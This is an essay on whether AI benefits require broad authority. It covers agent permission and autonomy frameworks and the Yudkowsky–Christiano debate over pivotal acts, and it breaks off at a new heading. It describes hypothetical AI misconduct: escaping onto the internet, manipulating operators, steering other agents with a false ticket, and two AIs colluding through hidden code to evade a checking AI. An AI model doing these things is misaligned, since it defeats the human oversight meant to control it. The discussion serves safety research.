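# Do the largest benefits of AI require giving AI systems broad authority?

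## What broad authority means and how it could trade off against harm

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. Most current agents are built around a large language model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a basic cycle in which the agent plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has to decide what it may access or change and when it needs a person's approval to continue.

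A larger dispute depends on that seemingly administrative decision. Some people hold that an AI system with narrow permissions cannot do the most important work. Others think that most of the value could come from bounded systems, meaning systems whose limits in scope, time or resources also cap the worst harm they can do. The two camps often misunderstand each other because "powerful" can refer to at least four different properties of a system.

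### Capability, authority, autonomy and reach

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) describes a coding agent that finds a vulnerability, writes a patch and submits it to a human reviewer, and a separate defence agent that changes firewall rules on a live network. Extending these examples slightly gives four jobs with increasing authority. When a company's software has a fault, an agent could report it, propose a fix, apply the fix to the running system, or manage the whole network, patching machines and blocking traffic as it sees fit.

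The same model could hold any of these jobs. Its capability, which is what it is able to do whether or not anyone allows it, stays the same when the company moves it between jobs, but its authority changes. Authority covers the tools, data, money and other systems a system may use without asking, and the decisions it may make. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, illustrates the difference by noting that being fit to run a warehouse unattended does not give a robot permission to work unattended in a care home.

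Companies already act on this difference. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe two systems that ExxonMobil keeps one level below what they could technically do. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job unaided, but a bad repair can corrupt every database downstream, so a human approves the consequential steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is at the bottom of a well. Zheng and colleagues explain the risks these limits avoided but give no figure for the work lost. Resolving the wider dispute would require that figure.

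Autonomy is how long and how far a system works without a human stepping in, and a system can have a lot of autonomy with little authority, or the reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs unsupervised in the background all day. Another agent might have many tools but consult its user before each use. The paper calls the range of tools an agent can use "agency", which largely overlaps with authority.

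Finally, reach is what a system can actually affect, which may be more than anyone meant to grant. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives two reasons. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the power to approve someone else's access, and an agent may influence other agents that hold permissions it lacks. Suppose the fault-reporting agent writes tickets, and a deployment agent reads them and patches whatever they name. The fault-reporting agent cannot change servers itself, but it can cause the deployment agent to change them by writing a false ticket.

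Parisel turns this into a graph. An arrow runs from agent U to agent V if U can write something that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that the "span" between their permitted actions passes a threshold set by the security owner. U's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. To compute the span of two actions, Parisel places all resources in a tree of organisational units and finds the smallest unit that contains both. If that unit is at depth D, the span is 2^−(2D+1), times a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. The span is between 0.5 and 1 for resources that meet only at the top of the company (D = 0), and between 0.125 and 0.25 for resources that meet in a top-level division (D = 1). Reading a file and overwriting the same file are at distance zero, so the measure reflects how widely influence could spread but not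 how bad the result would be. It is cautious about permitted channels, since it counts even those that may never carry anything harmful, but it doesn't cover an agent that breaks out of them.

### The dimensions of authority

Computer security has had a rule since the 1970s, called least privilege, that each user or program should get only the access its task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it first among ten principles for managing agents. The rule doesn't specify what to restrict, and several things can be restricted separately.

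Scope is the most familiar of these. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides it into which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which objects or recipients the agent may name in the call, and how much data the tool returns. The patching agent might have a deployment tool that works on one code repository and returns logs without the customer records. Scope also covers which permissions the agent may pass to sub-agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a sub-agent never receive more permission than the original human or institution intended to grant.

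An AI agent can have standing authority to act and still need clearance for a particular action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent with a limit of $10,000 per order. The system can still hold an $8,000 order if a required compliance clearance has not arrived.

How long an agent holds a permission matters because the agent still has that authority when it isn't using it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent at rest holds a small baseline of authority and can request more, within limits its owner set in advance. The extra authority lapses when its lease runs out. Each extension draws on a budget, and the amount deducted rises with the power of the permissions the agent already holds, becoming infinite for combinations that no agent should ever have at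 once. The agent sees these amounts while it plans, so it has a reason to choose a plan that needs less authority.

Then there is reversibility. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, rank agents by what they can perceive and affect:

- reasoning over text that a user supplies
- using safe local tools
- reading outside sources without changing them
- writing drafts and other entries that are cheap to undo
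- committing payments, final filings or official records

They point out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who approves it. A manager's signature doesn't make a payment easier to recover. A staging layer does help, because the agent writes to a draft and the real record stays unchanged until someone applies the draft. Zheng and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent that commits code to a version-control system, which keeps the old version, from one that sends commands to a chemical plant.

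The last dimension is how often the system must stop for a human's approval before continuing. Like all the other limits, approvals have drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate restrictions, and argues that a fair test would count wrongful refusals, the burden on users and the delay, as well as the attacks prevented.

Authority has so many dimensions that "broad" is not really one quantity. Shajari treats authority as a partial order, in which one grant counts as narrower than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect. Full control of one server for a year and full control of every server for an hour are incomparable, because the first lasts longer and the second covers more servers. Scales of authority from one to five, including the one in the toy case below, put all grants in a single order even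 when they are incomparable in this sense.

### Five levels, named by the user's role

The best-known scale for agents, from Feng and colleagues, measures autonomy by the role left to the user. Their running example is a research task about the economic effects of generative AI, but the last column of the table applies their levels to the software fault.

| Level and user's role | Who does what | Control the level must have | The software fault |
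|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and drives; the agent helps on request | Planning by the user; a request or approval before any action | An engineer hunts the fault and asks the agent to explain a function |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Handover of control in either direction; a shared view of progress | The agent drafts a patch while the engineer writes tests and edits the draft |
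| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work; the user gives direction | Rich ways to give feedback, beyond yes or no | The agent asks which of two repairs suits the product, then carries on |
| 4. Approver | The agent acts alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential step | Approval for consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | The agent finds, fixes and tests, and asks before it deploys |
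| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | An emergency off switch | The agent deploys too; the engineer can read the log or shut it down |

Feng and colleagues claim that a developer can choose among these levels while the model, the tools and the environment stay fixed. Autonomy is then a design decision and doesn't increase automatically as models improve. A developer can require a strong agent to consult its user before each action, and can safely let a weak one work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

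This seems right in only one direction. A developer can always hold an agent below the level it could manage, as ExxonMobil does, but raising it above that level just produces failures. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels reflects this limit. An evaluator runs the agent with no human help, then adds involvement round by round until the agent passes a chosen success threshold. The level depends on how much help the agent needed, so one that needs constant help cannot reach level five. Zheng and colleagues explicitly treat capability as an upper bound on permitted autonomy. They also object that the five user roles come with no procedure for judging the real-world effects of a failure at each level.

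Safin and Balta grant that autonomy and access are separate dimensions but argue that a designer cannot set them independently. Humans catch fewer errors when they supervise an agent less, so an unsupervised agent needs narrower access to be reliable. In their view, two designs work well today. One is a monitor that runs unsupervised but has read-only access, and the other is a "supertool" with powerful, often irreversible functions that a human triggers one at a time. They consider an agent with both wide access and high autonomy the most valuable in theory and the hardest to deploy. They acknowledge that their curves are a qualitative sketch, so how quickly safe access shrinks as supervision decreases still has to be measured.

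The gap between levels four and five may also be smaller than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will approve whatever appears on the screen. They add that if an agent needs only one simple approval to complete a risky task, it poses about the same risk as an agent that never asks for approval.

### Three benefits that may need different amounts of authority

A transformative benefit is a gain large enough to change the course of a society. The three most discussed are much faster economic growth, major advances in science and medicine, and protection from catastrophe. Whether AI needs broad authority to deliver them may differ from one to the next.

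Growth comes from a great many tasks, most of them ordinary. Forgoing the few that need great authority might reduce growth only slightly, unless the rest have to wait for them. Safin and Balta describe a small-scale version of this problem in a public office, where intake, checking, analysis, decision and notification form a chain. Speeding up one step doesn't raise total output if the bottleneck is another step, and human approval can easily be the bottleneck.

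Scientific work more often produces something people can inspect before anyone acts on it, such as a proof or a candidate drug. That makes it a natural fit for tool AI, which informs or advises while humans decide and act, rather than agent AI, which chooses and carries out actions itself.

Protection from catastrophe is the most contested benefit. Some of it resembles fixing a software fault on a larger scale. For example, the Singapore Consensus calls for AI tools that let defenders patch vulnerabilities faster, including those in critical infrastructure. This work divides into many small jobs that need only modest permissions. But some writers believe that safety will require a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and it isn't obvious that any collection of small permissions would be enough for that.

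### The trade-off as a curve

Each level of authority lets an AI system provide a certain amount of benefit and do a certain amount of harm in the worst case. Plotting benefit against worst-case harm gives a curve, and the dispute is about its shape at high levels of authority. The trade-off is sharp if a small cut in authority would lose most of the benefit, and marginal if it would lose little.

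Harm plausibly rises with authority because a system with more authority can fail in different ways. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, an agent that only makes recommendations can fail by giving bad advice, which a person may catch. Once the agent acts, it can fail by taking unwanted actions. When nobody supervises the steps, a mistake in the original goal or constraints affects the whole job. *ARC* adds that a highly autonomous machine can do large-scale damage before anyone has time to intervene.

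Suppose possible harm doubles at each of five levels of authority, and 100 units of value are available. In the spread-out case, 90 units are available by level three. In the concentrated case, a single task worth 80 units needs level five, and the other 20 units are spread across the levels in the same proportions as before.

| Level of authority | Worst-case harm | Value, spread-out case | Value, concentrated case |
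|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report faults | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| 2. Propose fixes | 2 | 70 | 14 |
| 3. Apply reversible fixes to one system | 4 | 90 | 18 |
| 4. Apply fixes to many systems | 8 | 95 | 19 |
| 5. Manage the whole network | 16 | 100 | 100 |

The harm column is the same whether value is spread out or concentrated, so an observer who looked only at the dangers could not tell the two cases apart. Dropping from level five to level three removes three quarters of the possible harm, but it loses 10 units of value if value is spread out and 82 if it is concentrated. Dropping only to level four loses 5 units or 81, respectively. The trade-off is therefore small when value is spread out and much larger when it is concentrated.

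The shape also affects how a cautious person should choose. Suppose someone would give up five units of value to avoid one unit of possible harm, a rate that has to account for how likely the worst case is. In the spread-out case, level three is best, with a net score of 90 − 5 × 4 = 70. In the concentrated case, level five is best, with 100 − 5 × 16 = 20, and no other level scores above 4. If the rate rises to seven, the best choice in the spread-out case is still level three, with 62. In the concentrated case it drops from level five, which now scores −12, to level one, which scores 1. No rate makes levels two, three or four the best choice when value is concentrated. People who believe in a sharp trade-off thus tend to have little interest in compromise, and on their assumptions they are correct, because a modest disagreement about risk puts them at opposite ends of the scale.

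One assumption behind this picture is that capability stays fixed. Safin and Balta expect a stronger model to do safely on its own what a weaker one could do only with approvals, which would change both the value and the danger of each level of authority. *ARC* adds that a more capable system can also do more harm when it acts without proper authorisation. So a curve drawn for one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

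The other assumption is that a system can affect only what it is authorized to affect. The table gives a level-three system a worst case of 4 because it is allowed to make only reversible changes to one machine. If it can steer other agents with wider permissions, or get past its own limits, its worst case might be 16. Cutting authority from level five to level three would then lose 10 or 82 units of value without preventing any harm.

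## The argument that no weak system can perform the decisive task

The best-known argument for a sharp trade-off comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. In 2022 he published a list of 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In several of the reasons, he argues that people could not protect themselves with an AI too weak to be dangerous. He places nearly all of the protective value at the top of the scale, as in the concentrated case above, and doubts that keeping a very capable system lower on the scale would limit the harm it could do.

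### Pivotal acts

The task Yudkowsky means is a pivotal act. He contributed to Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose entry *Pivotal act* reserves the term for events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or greatly improve the odds. Researchers had earlier used "pivotal" for catastrophes too, but had narrowed its meaning by late 2021. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* warns against applying the term to anything helpful, since Arbital's test is whether an event makes a large positive difference a billion years later.

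Yudkowsky thinks curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis both fail that test, because neither affects what happens when somebody builds a lethal AI. In his view, someone else's AI would kill the cured patients a little later anyway. This standard narrows the argument a good deal. Most people would consider a cure for cancer a transformative benefit, and nothing in the argument implies that a bounded system couldn't find one. When Yudkowsky speaks of a "safe-but-useless" trade-off, he means useless for stopping other developers.

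Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train and run most large AI systems. He doesn't propose doing this. He imagines an AI building tiny machines that find and destroy the chips worldwide, which he thinks would be harder to do safely than the easiest pivotal act he can think of. He uses the example as a mild overestimate of how much power it would take to stop everyone else. He also uses it to test safety proposals, by asking how a proposed method would control a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. In his experience, either the system in the proposal can't do anything that powerful, or the method doesn't work on one that can.

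The amount of power needed depends on how long the protection must last. A commenter suggested destroying every chip factory with nuclear weapons, and Yudkowsky replied that this would not be pivotal, because people would have rebuilt the factories a generation later. The commenter answered that for anyone who expects disaster within two years, ten more years to work on the problem would be pivotal enough. If a delay counts as pivotal, weaker systems and ordinary governments might be able to provide it.

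### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky wrote his list as a series of separate points. Put together, the relevant ones run as follows:

1. Others will soon be able to build an AI that destroys the world. He guesses that five more developers will have the means within two years of the first.
2. Someone has to stop them, and people have found no way to do it without AI.
3. Stopping them takes great power, on the order of burning all GPUs.
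4. No AI with that much power is passively safe, meaning safe because it is too weak to do great harm whatever it aims at.
5. Humans cannot check such an AI's plan well enough, before carrying it out, to know that it is safe.

The first four premises imply that there is no weak pivotal act, meaning one that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. The first developer must therefore run a system that could kill everyone and have some reason to believe that it won't. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its safety features keep working. His standard for success is low, in that he would accept an AI that performed the act with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people.

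The third premise does not distinguish capability from authority. Burning every GPU requires the capability to design the machines and the authority to release them, and a developer could in principle give a system one without the other.

The fourth premise is mainly about capability, but it also depends on a claim about authority. Yudkowsky's examples of dangerous systems include one with explicit permission to build nanotechnology and one that lacks permission but is clever enough to get onto the internet anyway and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. He also counts a system that can only talk to its operators, if it is clever enough to manipulate them. So he expects a sufficiently capable system to be able to do more than it is authorized to do. If he is right, restricting such a system's permissions gives up the benefit without removing the danger.

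The fifth premise is about authority alone. Without it, the argument would leave open an obvious alternative, in which a developer denies a very capable AI every tool and asks it only for a plan, which people then review and carry out themselves. Yudkowsky replies that a plan people could not have made must depend on something the AI knows and they don't. If the reviewers lack that knowledge, they can't work out what the plan will do. If they can trace all its effects, the AI is weaker than they are in that field, and they didn't need it. On this view, an approval step is nearly useless for the plans that matter, because the reviewers have to take them on trust.

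### High capability with narrow authority

Yudkowsky had earlier explored a design that keeps an AI's authority as narrow as its task allows. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) lists research problems in building an AI that could paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars. In the general design, described in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, the AI takes orders from people and can finish each order with bounded effort in a limited region of space and time. It can stop to ask its user about anything ambiguous, and its builders can try to limit its power to what the task requires. The opposite design, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a "sovereign", pursues long-term goals on its own judgement.

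Such a system might know far more than its users about its task. A "behaviorist genie" would understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology, but its designers would keep it from modelling human minds in any detail. This would presumably make it worse at manipulating people. Another kind of system would only answer questions. Research on "mild optimization", of which the quantilizer is the best-known formal example, looks for ways to make an AI stop at a good enough result.

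According to Arbital, choosing a task-directed system over a sovereign might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The narrow design also has a drawback that a sovereign avoids once it is running, because the people who control an obedient and very powerful tool face temptation every time they use it. A task-directed AI strong enough for a pivotal act would not be passively safe either, since it would still be lethal if its builders got it wrong. But they would have fewer things to get right, because a safe way to cure cancer is easier to specify than everything that people value.

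Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher (alignment being the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its builders intend), objected in a discussion below that entry that a system will operate at an enormous disadvantage if people must make every medium-term and long-term decision. Worse, he argued, people will need AI advice to make those decisions, and the advising systems will need human decisions of their own. If each consultation requires three more, the fourth layer down will contain 81. Christiano suggested that the AI should instead predict what its user would say and ask only occasionally. He expected its prediction errors to be harmless, because even a mediocre model of a person can predict that the person doesn't want to die.

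Yudkowsky replied that a powerful search for approved actions would find the rare proposal that a person would approve by mistake and that would kill them. He thought it much easier to get an AI to make a burrito with few side effects than to get it to predict everything people would think about burrito-making AI. He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is much harder to build than the narrow design. In this exchange, Yudkowsky defended frequent human checks as a source of safety, while Christiano thought they added little safety and imposed a large burden. These positions are almost the reverse of those the two men took in 2022. Neither had a measurement of the burden the checks would impose.

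### Whether protection needs one great act

Christiano's main answer to the list is *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if somebody had incredibly powerful unaligned systems running on a server farm, so he doesn't think limits on authority work at every level of capability. He also agrees that persuading every country not to build powerful AI would be hard. But he disagrees that protection has to come from one enormous act.

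Christiano lists three ways aligned AI could reduce the danger. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. The patching agent from the earlier examples does a little of the third, because every vulnerable server it repairs is one fewer for a hostile AI to take over. No single repair is pivotal, and each needs only modest permissions.

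Christiano also thinks the search for a pivotal act distorts people's judgement about politics. Many of Yudkowsky's examples give one AI company overwhelming force, which it then uses for a limited purpose such as restricting access to powerful computers. The same force would let the company dictate anything else it liked, so governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence and respond. Christiano therefore gives ordinary political persuasion, though it may be unlikely to succeed, better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity's survival.

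Yudkowsky concedes part of this. In a separate discussion, he said he could not see any current laboratory or its government knowingly going along with a pivotal act. He said he didn't know how to solve this problem, though he thought it less hopeless than alignment. So the pivotal act also requires authority that nobody seems willing to grant.

Yudkowsky objects that small contributions, even combined, would not prevent a catastrophe. Having a language model post well-argued scientific comments on social media would be pleasant, he says, but six months later some other laboratory would destroy the world anyway. One commenter complained that many plans sound somewhat helpful but would not end the danger even if people carried out all of them. A critic of the idea of a decisive task argued that heroic changes seldom make a complex system safe. One of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that AGI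 is too new for general rules about complex systems to settle the matter. That is fair, but it weakens confident pessimism as much as confident optimism. The critic then gave the example of a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe by adding protection at many points so that failures don't spread. A heroic intervention rarely saves a plant.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists and that humanity needs a large change of course, but denies that a single company, person or AI should bring that change about. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic-pulse devices disables any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a "pivotal process" if several states and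 companies each designed, built or installed a part.

Critch thinks the shared version is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier, because a laboratory that plans to burn everyone's GPUs frightens its rivals into racing to act first and has to employ people willing to destroy other companies' property and violate national borders. He does not predict that the shared version will succeed.

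Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded gentler than it is because it was vague. He asked how the owners of the pulse devices would monitor every computer on Earth, and what they would do to a country that refused. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be open about how frightening such plans are. Other commenters argued that a system for recognising rogue AI would have to take in a lot of data and accept regular software updates, so a clever enough AI could probably hack it. They also said that non-nuclear pulse devices seem to rely on explosive warheads, so a false alarm might mean firing a missile into another country.

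These objections suggest that dividing the authority among many institutions leaves the total about as large as before, though they don't affect Critch's point about who should act. Each participant might grant its AI little authority, while the network as a whole still has permission to destroy computers anywhere. Christiano's repairs and research results don't require that permission, since they don't involve destroying anything.

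### Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous

Much of the remaining dispute is about whether AI systems can do enough protective work to matter at a lower level of capability than they would need to cause a catastrophe despite the limits on them. If they can't, weak systems can't do the job. Yudkowsky denies that they can, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong.

Christiano's reason is that he expects AI systems to speed up research in small ways, by proposing ideas, finding faults in them and suggesting changes, well before they can double the pace of AI research. Systems that could build nanotechnology and overpower everyone would arrive later still, in a world already full of other advanced AI. By then, the earlier AI would have either greatly advanced human research or killed people "in more boring ways". He also expects early systems to manage large projects by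 training on small tasks with quick feedback, then combining those skills in big collaborations that at first include many humans. Yudkowsky had argued that practice on safe, cheap tasks could not produce an AI able to build nanotechnology. Christiano replies that this overlooks the kind of system people are likely to build.

An early critic of Yudkowsky's list thought its pessimism rested on an unstated assumption that AI would jump from weak systems, which can neither kill nor help, to strong ones, which do both. One of Yudkowsky's defenders gave the best answer, which was that gradual progress helps only if AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. If capability rises smoothly but reaches the dangerous level first, people drift into danger and may be worse off than after a jump. He asked the optimists to name a useful act that AI could perform before reaching that level, so that others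 could debate how useful and how dangerous it was.

It is reasonable to ask for an example of a weak pivotal act, but the lack of a public one is weaker evidence that none exists than Yudkowsky claims. Another reader of his list, who agreed with much of it, pointed out that anyone with a workable idea would have good reason not to publish it, because such ideas nearly always involve doing something the public would hate. The reader also saw no reason to assume that people couldn't perform some pivotal act without AI.

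Restricting an AI's authority moves both thresholds. Suppose a system with full access to tools becomes dangerous at 50 on some scale of capability and useful enough at 60. Confining it to answering questions makes it less useful at any given capability, since people have to do the rest, so the usefulness threshold might rise to 70. If the confinement works until the system reaches 80, the developer has gained a safe range from 70 to 80. If a system at 55 can already persuade people to release it, the developer has lost usefulness and gained almost nothing. Yudkowsky believes something like the second case. These numbers are invented, and a test of restricted agents would have to measure how far each threshold moves.

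Even where U comes first, the gap has to last long enough for someone to use it. Suppose it would last two years if AI gave no help with research. If AI doubles the pace of both alignment research and AI development, the gap shrinks to one year, in which researchers do two years' worth of alignment work, the same as without AI. They gain only if AI speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up AI development. If it multiplies the pace of alignment research by four and development by two, for example, they get four years' worth of work done in the gap. This arithmetic supports Christiano's limited claim that AI help doesn't make the problem go away, but does undermine the argument that self-improving AI must quickly reach the lethal range while alignment research stands still.

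A reviewer of the exchange who leans towards Yudkowsky's view showed how smooth progress could still leave little time. Christiano had modelled AI progress as growing at a rate equal to the square of its current level, dx/dt = x². The solution is x = 1/(T − t), a curve that rises gently for years and then steeply as t nears T. The reviewer added a second curve, which starts lower and grows faster, for AI designed specifically to improve itself.

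Suppose capability x follows x = 1/(10 − t) under the old approach, with t in years, while the new approach obeys dx/dt = 5x², giving x = 1/(5(6 − t)). The new approach starts a third as good as the old one. Both reach 0.2 at year five, so switching between them then causes no jump in capability. But the slope rises from 0.04 to 0.2, and the time left before the curve goes to infinity falls from five years to one. It is an open question whether real AI development contains a second curve of this kind, but someone extrapolating from the first would have no warning of it.

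A commenter proposed the most concrete candidate for a system between the thresholds, a confined language model that would write a textbook on alignment. It would have roughly the ability of ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working for twenty years, and present-day experts would check the book. The operators could wipe the model's memory, ask for several more textbooks and compare them, so a hidden flaw would survive only if every run inserted the same one without communicating. The commenter thought this much ability would probably be enough to solve alignment but probably not enough to deceive a team of experts. Humans evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything should overtake them at mathematics first.

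Others doubted that an AI could have the mathematical skill without the skill to deceive. Alignment concerns agents that may deceive their makers, they argued, so an AI that solves it must understand deception thoroughly. A useful design must also be secure against attack, so its author must think like an attacker. The commenter answered that some excellent human security researchers are poor at reading people, and that nobody has ever had to deceive an opponent who could reset their memory and inspect copies of their brain. This seems a fair reply for systems slightly above human ability, but it gives little reason for confidence about much stronger ones, and nobody in the discussion knew which kind the textbook would require.

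### Whether people can check the plan

The textbook proposal also works only if the experts' review works, which the premise about checking denies. Christiano considers that premise probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He says that in almost every field of research and development, verifying a solution is much easier than generating one. For example, someone who could never have found the two prime factors of a very long number can multiply them together and confirm the answer. Checking and finding are separate abilities here, whereas Yudkowsky's dilemma treats understanding a plan as nearly the same achievement as inventing it.

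Multiplication confirms only one stated property, though, but a plan for the physical world has effects that nobody thought to list. Yudkowsky gives the example of a thirteenth-century engineer who receives a design for an air conditioner. The engineer could inspect every part and still not know why cold air comes out, because the device relies on laws of physics that nobody had yet discovered. A plan involving human psychology might be just as hard for people today to understand.

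The answer to this dispute therefore probably depends on the output. People can easily check a formal proof, but they would struggle to check a swarm of machines that will operate across the planet. Alignment research falls in between. Experts can test its reasoning and try it on weaker systems, but they can't fully test whether it will hold for a system stronger than any they have built. Christiano's reply weakens the premise most if small results that people can inspect are enough to protect them, which is another reason it matters whether protection requires a single great act.

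People can check more of an AI's work if they divide a task into pieces small enough to judge separately. This makes it harder for the AI to mislead any one person. The reviewer who proposed the second growth curve doubted that this would work outside formal proofs, where each step is valid or invalid on its own. To follow a complicated informal argument, a reader may have to learn a new way of thinking, which nobody can do from a single piece of it.

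A second AI could do the checking instead. Yudkowsky replies that sufficiently advanced systems would find ways to cooperate against their operators. For example, the AI that designs a device might hide code in it that only the checking AI could see. That code would create a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs. He exempts systems of roughly human intelligence from this objection, which leaves some room for present methods.

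### The argument four years later

In the spring of 2026, a writer who says he is not an alignment researcher compared each point on Yudkowsky's list with the AI systems of the time. He still agreed with most of the list, including the claim that a powerful enough unaligned AI would kill everyone. But he found the points about weak systems less convincing than he once had, and he concluded that events had fit Christiano's views better than Yudkowsky's.

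The reviewer's strongest evidence concerns how developers build AI. They train models on large numbers of short tasks, and scientists get results by working closely with models that use tools, much as Christiano predicted when GPT-3 was the state of the art. The reviewer thought this widens the range of protective work that AI can do safely, because people remain involved and the tasks resemble those used in training. He also thought the phrase "pivotal act" misleads readers into believing that an AI must be able to burn all GPUs before it can help. Persuading governments to pause development and aligning the next model are different tasks, which may need different and less advanced skills.

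He rejected the premise about checking. By about April 2026, he wrote, AI models were much better than he was at finding security flaws. They could quickly read a program's entire source code and try dozens of unusual cases. Yet they did almost nothing that he couldn't have followed if they had explained each step, so their advantage lay in speed, persistence and numbers. This is a counterexample to the idea that an AI must be weaker than people if they can understand its actions. It is less useful as evidence about safety, because these models were apparently trying to help, and Yudkowsky is worried about plans from a system that is trying to deceive its reviewers.

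Commenters on the reassessment disagreed most about whether developers can improve one skill without improving the rest. Yudkowsky had written that nobody can build an AI that drives red cars but not blue ones. The reviewer thought this had turned out wrong in the way that matters, because companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular fields and the models improve fastest in those fields. One commenter replied that models which become good engineers also become good lawyers, and that specialised training puts a model only slightly ahead of the general frontier. He added that the models were better at software, which speeds up AI development, than at the conceptual research that alignment needs. Another commenter cited published results in automated alignment research as evidence against him. They agreed that the companies could probably measure how far the gains from such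 training spread to other fields, but none of them had the figures.

Another commenter explained why four years of steady progress might be poor evidence about danger. Risk may stay at zero until capability passes a danger threshold and rise only after that, like the function max(0, c − D), where c is capability and D is the threshold. Every model below the threshold would then look equally harmless, including the last one before it. The reviewer did not claim otherwise. He allowed that improving safety methods model by model, as the companies propose, might fail, and said that everything depends on how powerful a system people can build before present methods stop working. He complained that Yudkowsky's list gives no way to tell how powerful that is, because it uses phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" where it should make a prediction.

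Yudkowsky has drawn a different practical conclusion from the same premises. In a later discussion of Christiano's reply, he wrote that neither experiments on passively safe systems nor pure theory would solve the problem. He advised humanity to "back off and augment", meaning that people should stop building stronger AI and make themselves more intelligent before they try again. This would give people the dangerous level of capability, and he evidently trusts them with it more than he trusts AI. Critics asked why anyone afraid of smarter machines would be comfortable with superhumanly intelligent people who still had an ordinary desire for status. A defender answered that humans at least start out caring about other humans, and would probably continue to if the changes to their brains were not too radical.

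Following the advice also takes time. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that even if the leading developers all agreed to hold back, they would only delay the deadline unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere. The 2026 reviewer thought that governments, if serious, could hold off the development or deployment of AI for more than two years, even though algorithms keep improving. He pointed out that training the best models had come to require exponentially more resources and the cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. He cited Yudkowsky's recent book with Nate Soares in support.

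### What would refute each premise

The argument is a chain, so one false premise is enough to break it. The table gives evidence that would count against each.

| Premise | What it concerns | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Others will soon build dangerous AI | Competition between developers | A verified worldwide limit on training that lasts decades |
| Someone must stop them, with AI's help | The means available to people | A measure that people can carry out unaided and that keeps working |
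| Stopping them takes great power | Capability and authority together | A set of modest tasks that together leave a hostile AI unable to do catastrophic damage |
| Nothing that powerful is passively safe | Capability, and whether reach outgrows authority | A system that does decisive work and cannot escape its limits even when testers train it to try |
| Humans cannot check the plan | Authority, especially approval steps | Reviewers who reliably find flaws that a stronger system has hidden on purpose |

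The conclusion depends mostly on the premises about power and passive safety. Together they amount to the claim that U is above D, which Yudkowsky supports mainly with the absence of counterexamples and with his picture of what a very capable system could do. The premise about competition is the reason for urgency, and he has the least direct control over whether it stays true, since a treaty could make it false without any advance in AI safety.

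The premise about checking matters most to anyone deciding how much authority to grant. If it is false, a developer could keep a very capable system in an advisory role, review its proposals and still get much of the protective value. This premise is also the easiest of the five to test with existing models. Researchers can have a strong model plant errors in its work, then count the errors that expert reviewers catch.

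## Whether systems that only advise can match systems that act

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed keeping advanced AI in an advisory role ten years before Yudkowsky published his list. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the organisation that later became MIRI. Karnofsky complained, among other things, that the organisation assumed advanced AI would be an agent and neglected the possibility that it could be a tool.

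In the argument that followed, people often confuse whether bounded systems could deliver most of the value of AI with whether rival companies and governments would leave them bounded. It is consistent to believe that bounded systems could deliver most of the value and that rivals would not leave them bounded.

### Calculating an action without carrying it out

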